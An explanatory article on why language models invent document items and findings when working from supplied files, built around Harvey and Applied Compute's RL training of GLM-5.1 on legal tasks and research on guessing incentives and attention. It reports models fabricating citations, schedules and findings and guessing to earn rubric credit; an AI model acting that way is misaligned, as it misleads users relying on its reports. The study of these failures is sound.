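# Grounding in source documents: why a model invents document items and findings, and how training can reduce this without a hallucination penalty

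## What does it mean for a model to invent a source item or a finding?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, having learned from a large amount of text which piece tends to come next. Many people use these models to work on documents. A lawyer might supply a folder of contracts and ask for a memo, or a scientist might supply a paper and ask for a summary. The files or passages supplied for a task are its *source documents*, and the answer should come from them. Sometimes the model instead refers to an exhibit that nobody supplied, or reports a result that no file contains, in the same confident prose as the rest of the answer. This is usually called *hallucination*, though that word also covers several other errors.

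In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a paper Illingworth had co-written about poetry workshops and environmental change. Claude wrote that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth recognised the error only because he had co-written the paper. As he recounted in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), the study was qualitative, never looked at memory and contained no such figure.

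### How documents reach a model, and how developers train it

A model can draw on its *context*, the text in front of it as it writes, and on its *knowledge from training*, which is whatever it can state without reading it in the supplied files. Short files can go into the context whole. For larger collections, many products use retrieval-augmented generation. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hallucination-Free?* that a search system first picks out passages that look relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with those passages in its context. They call this an "open-book" setting. In this setting, a model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* can take it from the retrieved record instead of depending on what it retained from training.

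Other systems give the model tools to find and read the documents itself. *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, from the legal-software company Harvey, describes one such system. The files sit in a closed-off computing environment, and the model issues commands such as "read", which opens a file, and "grep", which searches files for a string of characters. The *harness* is the software that surrounds the model and supplies its tools, files and instructions. When the working transcript grows too long for the context, Harvey's harness has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. A file can therefore be among the source documents but not in the context, because the model never opened it or has only a summary of it left.

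Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens before it. Chuang (2026), in *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole text of T tokens as a product of such predictions:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Pretraining raises the probability that the model assigns to real texts. This objective doesn't refer to a source document and encourages text that is plausible in general, as Jacovi, Wang and colleagues point out in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). In fine-tuning, the model then trains further on chosen examples of good answers. Finally, in *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model makes attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

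Harvey builds its training tasks from the client's files and an instruction written like a partner's request, then grades the finished work. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including all tool use, and in legal work it can be long. A *rubric criterion* is one pass-or-fail requirement on the finished work, such as stating a given figure with its source, and the *grader* is the model that checks whether the work meets it. The *rubric pass rate* is the share of criteria met. The *all-pass rate*, which is much stricter, is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion.

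Many RL methods then compare rollouts within a group. If four rollouts for the same memo score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8, so the best has an *advantage* of +0.1 and the worst has an advantage of −0.1. Training reinforces the best rollout and discourages the worst, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. In the simplest version, every sentence in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether the sentence is good or bad.

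### Three files and a memo

Suppose a lawyer whose client wants to buy a software company gives a model three files: the draft purchase agreement, a list of customers with each one's annual revenue, and an email in which the seller reports that the largest customer, Harrow, has asked for a discount. The agreement's schedules are numbered 1 to 3. The model writes a memo that includes the sentences "Schedule 4.2 lists the contracts that need a customer's consent" and "The documents disclose a regulatory inquiry into the company." There is no Schedule 4.2, and none of the files mentions an inquiry.

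A statement is *grounded* if the source documents support it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by putting "According to" and the source in front of the statement and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. "According to the customer list, Harrow brings in half of the revenue" passes if the list has $4 million for Harrow and $8 million in all, even if the word "half" never appears in it. Rashkin and colleagues accept such arithmetic. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, likewise accept paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. The test is less clear when an inference also needs outside knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of three films whose running times add up to 558 minutes. The sum is easy, but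 to accept it as the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, a reader must already know which films make up the trilogy.

In the memo, Schedule 4.2 is an *invented source item*, meaning a document, clause, exhibit, table or quotation that the model refers to but that is not in the source documents. The inquiry is an *invented finding*, meaning a fact, figure or conclusion that the model presents as coming from the source documents when they do not support it. Both terms adapt the wording of Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026), which says the untrained model sometimes "hallucinates source document items or invents findings from outside the provided documents". One can occur without the other. If clause 7 of the agreement did list the contracts that need consent, the memo would be right in substance and only the schedule would be invented.

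### Why a true statement can still be ungrounded

Suppose a regulator really did open the inquiry last spring, and the model's training data included newspaper coverage of it. The sentence in the memo is still ungrounded, because it includes the false claim that the documents disclose the inquiry. A lawyer who relies on it may believe that the seller disclosed the inquiry, and disclosure can affect what the buyer may claim after the sale. Nobody who has only the three files could tell whether the inquiry is real.

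Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, make the same separation with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that has to answer from the document replies that they took place in Paris, an answer that "may be factual, but hallucinated". Magesh and colleagues have a legal version: a response correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They label it "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination. (Their own use of "grounded" is narrower than the one above. It requires a valid reference to the law that actually governs the question, so a faithful report of an inapplicable case fails.)

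Support does not guarantee truth either. If the seller's email understates the discount that Harrow wants, a memo that repeats the figure is grounded but false. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to a separate measure.

Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may include background knowledge that isn't in the source, as long as it is factual. In their example, a summary correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gives the year. But over 90% of the additions they found in machine-written summaries were wrong. Those summaries were single sentences about BBC articles, written by small systems in 2020, so we can infer little from that figure about current models. In document work, whether a true addition is a fault depends mostly on the instructions. Jacovi and colleagues instruct the model in their prompts to answer only from the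 supplied text. A lawyer who also wants outside knowledge can ask the model to label it separately.

### Neighbouring errors

Four other errors turn up in the same kind of memo, and it is easy to confuse them with invention.

| Sentence in the memo | What the files contain | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Harrow has cancelled its contract." | The email reports a request for a discount | Misreading a real passage |
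| "The agreement records Harrow's request for a discount." | The request is in the email | Attributing a real passage to the wrong file |
| "Separately from the files, press reports describe a regulatory inquiry." | Nothing, but the reports exist | Adding a true outside fact |
| No sentence about Harrow's request | The email reports it | Omission |

If a memo misreads an email, a reader can compare the two and see where they differ, but an invention has no source passage to compare it with. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, makes a similar distinction. Citing Article 1300 of a Civil Code that has only 1,260 articles is fabrication. Describing Article 1062, which governs joint marital property, as a rule on joint marital debts falls in another category, as does citing the right article but the wrong paragraph. The distinction is less clear when a summary claims more than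 its source does. Illingworth now sees this more often than outright invention, as when a summary presents a correlation in the paper as a cause. Such a claim is ungrounded, but "misreading" describes it better than "invention" because it is based on a real passage. Magesh and colleagues consider a real citation that fails to support its claim potentially more dangerous than a fabricated case, because it is harder to spot.

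The outside fact in the table is not an invented finding, because the memo does not present it as coming from the files. It is an error only if the instructions prohibit outside knowledge.

A model can avoid every invention by writing very little, but it then omits information the user needs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, treat incompleteness as a separate problem from hallucination. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a request for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell, answered with the statement that the company "faced challenges in Q3". They disqualify this answer, which is fully grounded but useless. *Abstention* means saying that the documents do not contain the answer, or leaving the point out. It is the right response unless the documents do contain the answer, in which case it is an omission.

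### The trouble with "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Researchers distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations but define the terms differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document and extrinsic if it adds material that is not there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines intrinsic output as contradicting the source and extrinsic output as something that can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source, and that may be true. Schedule 4.2 is extrinsic under both definitions, at least if the agreement does not expressly rule it out.

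Bang and colleagues then redefined both words. They use "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" for output inconsistent with the input, including content the input does not support. Schedule 4.2 therefore changes from extrinsic to intrinsic. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also use "extrinsic" for flawed internal knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines both meanings, defining extrinsic text as text that conflicts with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. The real but undisclosed inquiry meets only the second condition. In law, *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) applies "intrinsic" to a model that distorts or overgeneralises the legal materials it has received. Chuang prefers "contextual"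 and "parametric". Zhang and colleagues use "input-conflicting", but one of their examples is a temple name that does not appear in the supplied text about Steve Jobs, so it does not strictly conflict with the input.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that a comparison across hallucination benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods". In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the differences between definitions to three choices, often unstated, that every definition involves: what counts as the reference for truth, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher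 would call that a hallucination, but someone testing general knowledge might not.

Liu and colleagues also classify claims as true, false or unknown, and count only false ones as hallucinations. In the memo example, judged by the three files alone, "the company is under inquiry" is unknown, while "the documents disclose an inquiry" is false. The terms "invented source item" and "invented finding" focus on the false claim about the documents, and they do not depend on what the training data contained.

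### What an explicit hallucination penalty would be

An *explicit hallucination penalty* is a term in the reward that lowers the score because a statement is unsupported. A simple version would be:

reward = (criteria met ÷ all criteria) − λ × (number of unsupported statements)

where λ sets the price of each one. Say the rubric for the memo has ten criteria, the memo meets eight, and none of the ten concerns schedules or inquiries. Without the penalty it scores 0.8. With λ at 0.1, the two inventions bring it down to 0.6. Delete both sentences and the score is 0.8 under either reward, so the plain rubric gives the clean memo no advantage over the one with the inventions.

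Wang and colleagues use a harsher rule for long answers. The main part of their reward is 1 if the reference material supports every claim and 0 otherwise, with smaller deductions for bad formatting and thin content. They frame it as a reward for support, but one invented schedule in the memo would reduce the main part from 1 to 0.

Even without a hallucination penalty, some inventions can keep a model from earning reward. If a criterion requires the model to say where the agreement lists the contracts that need consent, an invented "Schedule 4.2" fails it, as would any other wrong answer or a blank. The grader marks the requirement as unmet but deducts nothing for the fabrication itself.

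Harvey and Applied Compute report that GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, made things up less often after they trained it on legal tasks, even though they used no explicit hallucination penalty.

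## What was observed when GLM-5.1 was trained on legal work?

Harvey ran the project with Applied Compute, a company that trains models for other businesses, and in June 2026 the two published almost identical accounts of it. They used tasks from Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) and tested the model on 180 tasks kept out of training. The rubric pass rate rose from 0.853 to 0.913, and the all-pass rate from 0.059 to 0.126. The evidence about invention is a small part of that gain and comes from 70 of roughly 10,000 criteria.

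### The tasks and their rubrics

Harvey released LAB in May 2026 with more than 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks in which the model gets a folder of client files and an instruction of about fifty words, and must produce a finished document such as a memo. The folder holds all the client material the task needs, mixed with files that may not matter.

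One example task concerns the $458 million purchase of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions. The model has to find the contract terms that take effect when Crestview's ownership changes, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the board. The folder contains eight important contracts, along with other documents such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. Because Crestview is fictional, training can supply general law but no true facts about the company. Any contract or revenue figure the model adds from outside the folder is almost certainly false as well as ungrounded.

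The rubric for this task has 57 criteria, which cover nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the files. One criterion checks whether the memo says that an exclusive licence would become non-exclusive after the sale. Others require the memo to total the financial exposure or reconcile definitions that differ between contracts. Criteria can be very specific, like this one from another LAB task, given in *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026): "Executive Summary includes total contract value of $43.2 million."

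Wording like that gives the grader the right answer, so it can grade the memo without the contracts. It would fail a memo that puts the value at $40 million, but it would pass one that gives $43.2 million and cites a nonexistent amendment, unless another criterion covers the amendment.

### What the grader can see

Public descriptions of LAB indicate that the grader is not given the source documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and runs its own version of LAB, says that Harvey's grader gets only the title of the task, while its own also gets the full instructions. The company's published grading prompt includes the task, the finished work and the criteria, but not the client's files. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on automatically improving harnesses, uses LAB with a grader that is given the finished work and one criterion at a time. Harvey and Applied Compute gave their grader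 four criteria per call, and they do not mention giving it the files.

LAB also doesn't seem to have a general rule against unsupported statements. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) write in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* that the rubrics set out what a passing answer "must include", and none of their example criteria forbids anything. The benchmark has more than 75,000 criteria, so a few may well penalise a particular false statement. But to enforce a general ban, a grader without the files would have to guess which statements are unsupported.

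The rubrics also have faults. According to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Harvey later removed 17 unsolvable criteria from a private set of 120 test tasks and replaced a source document that did not match its task. If the files do not contain the answer a criterion requires, the model can meet the criterion only by guessing, so training on it would reward invention. The companies do not report whether GLM-5.1's training tasks had such faults.

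### How the companies checked the grader

Harvey normally grades LAB with two large models from different developers and averages the results. That is expensive in RL, where each rollout needs dozens of verdicts, so the companies looked for a cheaper grader.

Harvey and Applied Compute ran 50 tasks with more than 2,500 criteria in total, and had each candidate grader grade the work three times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, at the time the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on over 95% of the criteria. (Harvey says the Opus version was 4.8, and Applied Compute says it was 4.7.) The companies treated those shared verdicts as correct and compared the smaller models with them. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, matched more than 97% of them. The even smaller GPT-5 Nano matched about 95%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 82%. The best four graders, including GPT-5 Mini, repeated their own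 verdicts on at least 98.9% of criteria.

The companies chose GPT-5 Mini. Putting 16 criteria in each call would have cut the cost to a fortieth of the original set-up's, but they used four per call in the final tests to be more cautious.

This is decent evidence that GPT-5 Mini applies the rubric much as a stronger model would, but weaker evidence that its verdicts are right. The comparison leaves out the criteria on which the two strong models disagreed, which are probably the hardest, and the companies do not describe any check by lawyers. They also do not report having a different grader score the trained model, which would have shown whether it had learned to score well with GPT-5 Mini in particular. If none of the graders has the files, they can also agree with each other and still miss inventions.

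### The harness and the training

The companies started from LAB's public harness and changed it where they saw models fail. They limited how much text a tool could return, repaired badly formed commands, rewrote the tool descriptions and added reminders to produce the final document. They also had the model summarize its transcript when it reached 131,072 tokens, up to four times per task. About 10% of the untrained model's rollouts had been running out of context, which is unsurprising because one task in ten comes with nearly 100,000 tokens or more of source documents.

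Most models improved with the new harness alone, but GLM-5.1 scored about the same as before and improved only after the companies trained it. They tested the untrained and trained models in the same final harness, so the harness alone cannot explain the difference between them.

The training was full-parameter RL, which can change every weight in the model rather than only a small set of added ones. It was also asynchronous, so the model kept producing new rollouts while the system learned from earlier ones. The companies did trial runs with two other open-weight models, Qwen 3.6 35B A3B and Kimi K2.6, and chose GLM-5.1 because it had the best score before training.

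The reward formula is unpublished. It evidently used the rubric, but it is unknown whether the reward was just the rubric pass rate or also included something like a bonus for perfect work.

### The results, and how much of them is grounding

After training, GLM-5.1 had a higher rubric pass rate than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, both at their highest reasoning settings. It came second to Opus 4.8 on all-pass rate. Newer models have scored higher on other versions of LAB. In November 2026, Vals AI reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria and passed 27.1% of tasks, though with a different harness, test set and graders.

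An all-pass rate of 0.126 means that the trained model met every criterion on about 23 of the 180 tasks, up from about 11. It also opened files less often and read smaller parts of them, so the better score did not depend on reading more of the documents.

Before training, the model failed about 1,500 of the roughly 10,000 criteria. The companies name three behaviours that improved, and for each they count the criteria that went from failing to passing:

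| Behaviour | Criteria that went from fail to pass | Share of the 1,500 initial failures | Compared with the net gain of about 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the required file | 185 | 12% | 31% |
| Exact figures and calculations | 243 | 16% | 41% |
| Grounding | 70 | 5% | 12% |

The net gain is the rise of 0.06 in the pass rate multiplied by 10,000 criteria. On grounding, Harvey writes: "Despite not training against an explicit hallucination penalty, we see this behavior drop". Harvey's version adds that the drop came as the model improved on criteria about referring to specific passages, a clause that Applied Compute's version lacks. Neither company publishes a count of inventions before and after, so it is not clear whether anyone measured the drop directly or inferred it from those criteria. (The reasons why it might have happened come later.)

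The figures in the table are gross counts, which leave out criteria that the untrained model passed and the trained model failed. If there were 30 such criteria for grounding, the net improvement in grounding would be 40 criteria, not 70. If there were 200 across all criteria, a net gain of 600 would mean that 800 went from fail to pass, and the 70 grounding criteria would be 9% of those. The companies do not report how many criteria went from pass to fail for any of the three behaviours, but they do report that scores fell slightly in a few practice areas, so there must have been some.

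Some flips are also noise. A grader that repeats 98.9% of its own verdicts would change about 110 out of 10,000 if it graded identical work twice. The companies reduced this noise by grading everything three times and averaging the results. However, they do not say whether the model attempted each task more than once, and a second attempt would pass and fail somewhat different criteria. The 70 should therefore not be treated as precise, although this doesn't mean it is an accident, since noise can move the result in either direction.

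The 70 flips are harder to interpret individually. As with Schedule 4.2, a criterion fails whether the citation is invented, wrong or missing, and passes once the model cites the right passage. The companies attribute the 70 flips to less invention but do not explain how they sorted the criteria. The figure could also be too low. The untrained model sometimes rounded 1.9 to 2 or got a calculation wrong, and the companies count those errors under exactness. Rounding is not invention, but a badly miscalculated total that the memo presents as the client's figure comes close to an invented finding.

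### One memo before and after training

The companies also publish excerpts from a single task, in which a client needs a memo on the structure, risks and next steps of a proposed acquisition of Prism, a diagnostics company. The model scored 0.061 on this task before training and 0.803 after.

Much of what went wrong in the untrained run involved tools. The model opened an entire spreadsheet, which filled its context with more than 200,000 characters. It wrote its own script to create a Word file, although the harness had a tool for that, and the script failed. Then it looked for the finished file in the wrong folder. The run scored 0.061, while this model averaged 0.853 across the test, so the missing or broken file probably explains the low score more than the memo's wording does.

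In one excerpt from its memo, the untrained model discusses "the Pinnacle/Meridian Transaction". The companies say it focused on the wrong acquisition after reading too many files too broadly. That explanation implies that the transaction is in the files. If so, the model chose the wrong material but did not invent it. In another excerpt, the model writes that "post-merger pricing power will increase", which is too vague to earn credit and doesn't refer to any document.

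The last excerpt is the most likely to contain an invention. The memo raises concerns about ClearScript PBM, which it calls a wholly owned subsidiary of Meridian, and the companies say that the claim lacks evidence. If no file mentions ClearScript, the subsidiary is an invented finding. But the name is oddly specific, and it may well be in a file that the memo didn't cite. The companies do not say whether any file mentions it. At most one of the three excerpts therefore shows the behaviour that the companies say became less common, and none clearly shows an invented source item.

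The trained model's excerpts are much more precise. It cites "the Kinney-Thornbury Pricing Email (August 12, 2024)", and a reader can confirm the sender and date because the published tool output shows the model opening an email that has both. It also reports hospital contracts worth $76 million a year, or 30.8% of Prism's revenue, and purchases of about $620,000 in allergy testing kits. The companies call these details grounded, which is probably true, but they do not show the source passages.

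This pair of memos is only an illustration, and an unusual one. The score rose by 0.74, compared with an average rise of 0.06. The task also appears to be about antitrust law, the practice area in which the model improved most.

### Why the criteria do not give a hallucination rate

Harvey did not publish a hallucination rate for GLM-5.1. Measuring one requires checking the statements in the finished memos against the files. Harvey has published such a rate for its Assistant product, 0.2% over 1,688 sentences.

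A model can meet nearly every criterion and still make things up. When Artificial Analysis launched its version of LAB in July 2026, it scored models on the rubric alone (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). Harvey then found in studies with legal experts that when two answers were otherwise thorough, hallucinations were a main reason for preferring one over the other. So the two companies added a separate check of each document against the source files. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of criteria but averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task, meaning errors that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra meets 93.8% of criteria and averages 0.06.

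That comparison is between different models, and the two measures may be more closely correlated while a single model trains. The check counts contradictions of the files as well as inventions. Still, a 28-fold difference between two models with similar pass rates shows that a pass rate can be a poor measure of invention.

The 185 flips for producing the required file could also have raised the number of inventions per task, even as the rate per sentence fell. A memo that the model never delivered contains no inventions, so learning to deliver its work every time gave the model more chances to invent something a reader would see. A count of passed criteria would not show such an increase.

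The companies also did not train a second copy of GLM-5.1 with a hallucination penalty, so we don't know whether a penalty would have reduced invention further, or how much it would have harmed the rest of the work. Nor did they train a copy without the criteria on specific passages, which would have tested whether those criteria caused the reduction.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, since Harvey sells legal AI and Applied Compute sells the training. Harvey also wrote the benchmark. I don't think this is a reason to disbelieve the numbers, and the companies acknowledge that criteria tied to all three behaviours still fail after training. They plan to use a different training method to strengthen grounding. At a pass rate of 0.913, about 870 criteria still fail, but the companies do not say how many concern grounding.

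### Tenet, a later run on similar tasks

In August 2026 Harvey announced Tenet, which it trained with the company Fireworks from the open-weight model Kimi K3, on tasks with the same structure. Fireworks reports an all-pass rate on LAB of 19.7% for Tenet, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3 before training. Harvey attributes the improvement to broad gains on criteria about detail and citations. This is at least consistent with what happened to GLM-5.1, but the announcement has no count of inventions either.

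The reward Harvey described for Tenet combines the share of criteria met with a count of the legal issues solved, adds a bonus for perfect work and slightly favours shorter documents. The description includes no term for unsupported statements. We can't infer the formula for GLM-5.1 from this, because Harvey trained that model with a different partner. For its Review Table product, however, Harvey shaped the reward to encourage precise citations.

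## Why does a model invent things when the documents are in front of it?

Harvey and Applied Compute gave GLM-5.1 a folder with everything each task needed, but they report that it still sometimes cited items that were not there. They do not say why. Research on other models points to five causes: scoring that favours guessing over leaving an answer blank, knowledge from training that competes with the text, inputs too long to use reliably, files that never reach the model in readable form, and fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model. Most of the experiments involve small models and short answers, so applying their results to a long legal memo is partly an inference.

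### Pressure to answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models guess. It argues that pretraining produces errors and that the usual way of grading models makes those errors persist.

For pretraining, they compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can act as such a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model assigns it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

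rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgements) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling them. The middle term is also small for something like birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. When both terms are small, the bound depends mainly on the misjudgements. Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". A model that always says "I don't know" escapes the bound, but only by being badly calibrated.

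Birthdays are hard because no pattern connects a person to a date. Kalai and colleagues show that, for such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

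Later training could teach the model to abstain. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or a blank. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way, while the tenth gives only partial credit for abstaining. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore favor models that guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

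They propose charging for mistakes and stating the price in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for a blank, when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at a threshold of t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The September 2025 preprint gives 2 points for 0.75, apparently a slip.) At t = 0 there is no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank.

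A model graded on rubric criteria without a penalty is in that last position. Suppose one criterion for the acquisition memo is to say which of three schedules lists the contracts that need consent, and the model has not found the list. Picking a schedule at random gets the credit a third of the time, while admitting that it could not find the list never does. The explicit penalty described earlier would change this. With ten criteria, each is worth 0.1. If λ is also 0.1, a wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

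The first half of the argument applies only partly to supplied documents. The theorem allows for prompts, and a prompt can include a contract. But the bound only matters where the model cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones, and having the contract often makes them easy to tell apart. A reader can find out that the agreement has no Schedule 4.2 without having memorised it. How often a fact appeared in pretraining also shouldn't matter much if the model can read it in the document.

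A closer parallel is another of their examples, in which DeepSeek-V3 had to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In each of ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the whole word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a model poorly suited to the task, not to missing knowledge. Much invention from documents probably happens in a similar way, when a model searches or compares passages badly.

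The half of the argument about grading applies much better here. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that can search still gains by guessing whenever the search doesn't give it a confident answer. With documents, a model can also earn full credit for an ungrounded claim if it remembers a true fact that the files lack and that fact matches the grader's reference answer.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to scoring rules. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), describes an experiment in which four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered short factual questions. All four abstained more often when the prompt said that abstaining would earn partial credit. The experiment also tested a simple fix, asking each model twice and abstaining if the answers disagreed. This lowered the models' scores under the ordinary scoring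 rule but raised them under the partial-credit rule. The experiment can't show whether binary grading taught the models to guess in the first place. Testing that would require training runs that differ only in the scoring rule.

### Knowledge from training against the text

A model that guesses "Schedule 4.2" in an agreement whose schedules are numbered 1 to 3 is using knowledge from training to fill a gap with what such documents usually contain. In many American acquisition agreements, each schedule takes its number from the clause it belongs to, so a model that has seen thousands of them will have learned phrases like "Schedule 4.2".

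*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of tools that pull data out of published medical studies, describes a similar case. Models fine-tuned on reports of randomised trials were given another kind of study, and they supplied details that one would expect in a trial report. Models without this fine-tuning also made up numbers of participants. These findings come from individual studies up to 2024, on models that are now old, but they show the pattern clearly.

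Knowledge from training can also override what a document says. If a document gives an unusual dose for a common drug, the model may write the usual one. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer adds information to a running internal state in two ways. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, including the documents, and each head divides a fixed amount of attention among those tokens. *Feed-forward layers* then work on each position separately, and they hold much of what the model learned in training. Researchers often treat attention as reading and feed-forward layers as recall, although attention layers store some facts too.

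Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, looked at the reading side. For each attention head, they compared the average attention that a token of the supplied text receives with the average that a token of the model's own output receives:

lookback ratio = A(context) ÷ (A(context) + A(output))

The ratio is 0.5 if both kinds of token get the same attention on average, and lower if the model attends more to what it has just written. The researchers trained a simple classifier on these ratios to detect unsupported passages written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on question answering, the classifier was tested on news summaries. When the passages were marked out in advance, it scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it had to scan the text in chunks of eight tokens, the score fell to 0.66. In another test, the classifier chose among eight possible continuations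 at each step, and the number of faulty summaries out of 1,000 fell from 510 to 414.

Low attention to the documents therefore goes along with invention, but it may not be the main cause. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied the same model on RAGTruth, a collection of answers with hallucinations marked by human annotators. For each attention head, they measured how closely each generated token matched the parts of the source that the head attended to most. The match was closer in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. In hallucinated answers, the later feed-forward layers also changed the model's prediction more. When they disturbed the heads that copy text, or amplified those late layers, correct answers became less likely, more so than when they did the same to other parts of the model. They concluded that the heads had mostly attended to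 the right text, and that the model lost the information afterwards.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found a result that doesn't fit the explanation that recall causes invention. They had two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, write reports from up to 15 documents, and examined each model's internal activity as it wrote the number of a source. The feed-forward layers were *more* active when the citation was correct. Strong recall seems to help when it agrees with the text or adds to it, and to do harm when it runs independently of the text. Their detector is too weak to settle this, since about two thirds of the citations it flagged on the larger model were correct. They also count a real fact cited to the wrong document as a hallucination, although it is misattribution as defined here.

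In the most direct experiment, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*) isolated the part of the attention output that comes from the evidence passage in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then took real hallucinations from RAGTruth and restarted generation just before each false fact. The models stated the supported fact about 62% of the time with the evidence contribution in place, and 8% to 14% of the time without it.

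Chen and colleagues also amplified the evidence contribution in a set of cases where the models' preferred next token was wrong. Without amplification, only 29% of continuations stated the supported fact. Multiplying the contribution by four raised this to 58%, while adding a random signal of the same strength didn't help. In many cases, then, the evidence was present inside the model but too weak when the model chose the figure or name. The other 42% of continuations still didn't state the supported fact, so weakness that this kind of amplification can repair cannot be the whole explanation.

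Models may be especially likely to invent things when the source is a table. A model receives a spreadsheet as one long line of text, in which a revenue figure can be far from its column heading. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge (2026)* cites earlier work in which models rely on what they remember from training instead of the supplied text when the evidence is weak or ambiguous, and suggests that flattening a table weakens the evidence in this way. If so, a model would be more likely to invent a customer's revenue when reading a customer list than when reading an email that gives the same figure in a sentence.

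### Long inputs and summarised transcripts

An attention head has the same total attention to distribute whether the input is 2,000 tokens long or 200,000. The distribution is very uneven, so a relevant clause can still stand out in a long input, but it competes with more text, much of which may look similar. In a folder of eight software contracts, each with a termination clause, the model can miss the right clause or attach one contract's notice period to the customer named in another.

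*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measures how invention varies with input length. Roig generated artificial documents from a database, so he knew everything in them and could ask about people and companies that appeared nowhere, or about a detail that a particular document left out. Any specific answer to such a question is an invention. He tested 35 open-weight models on inputs of 32,000 tokens, and also tested those that could accept longer inputs on 128,000 and 200,000 tokens.

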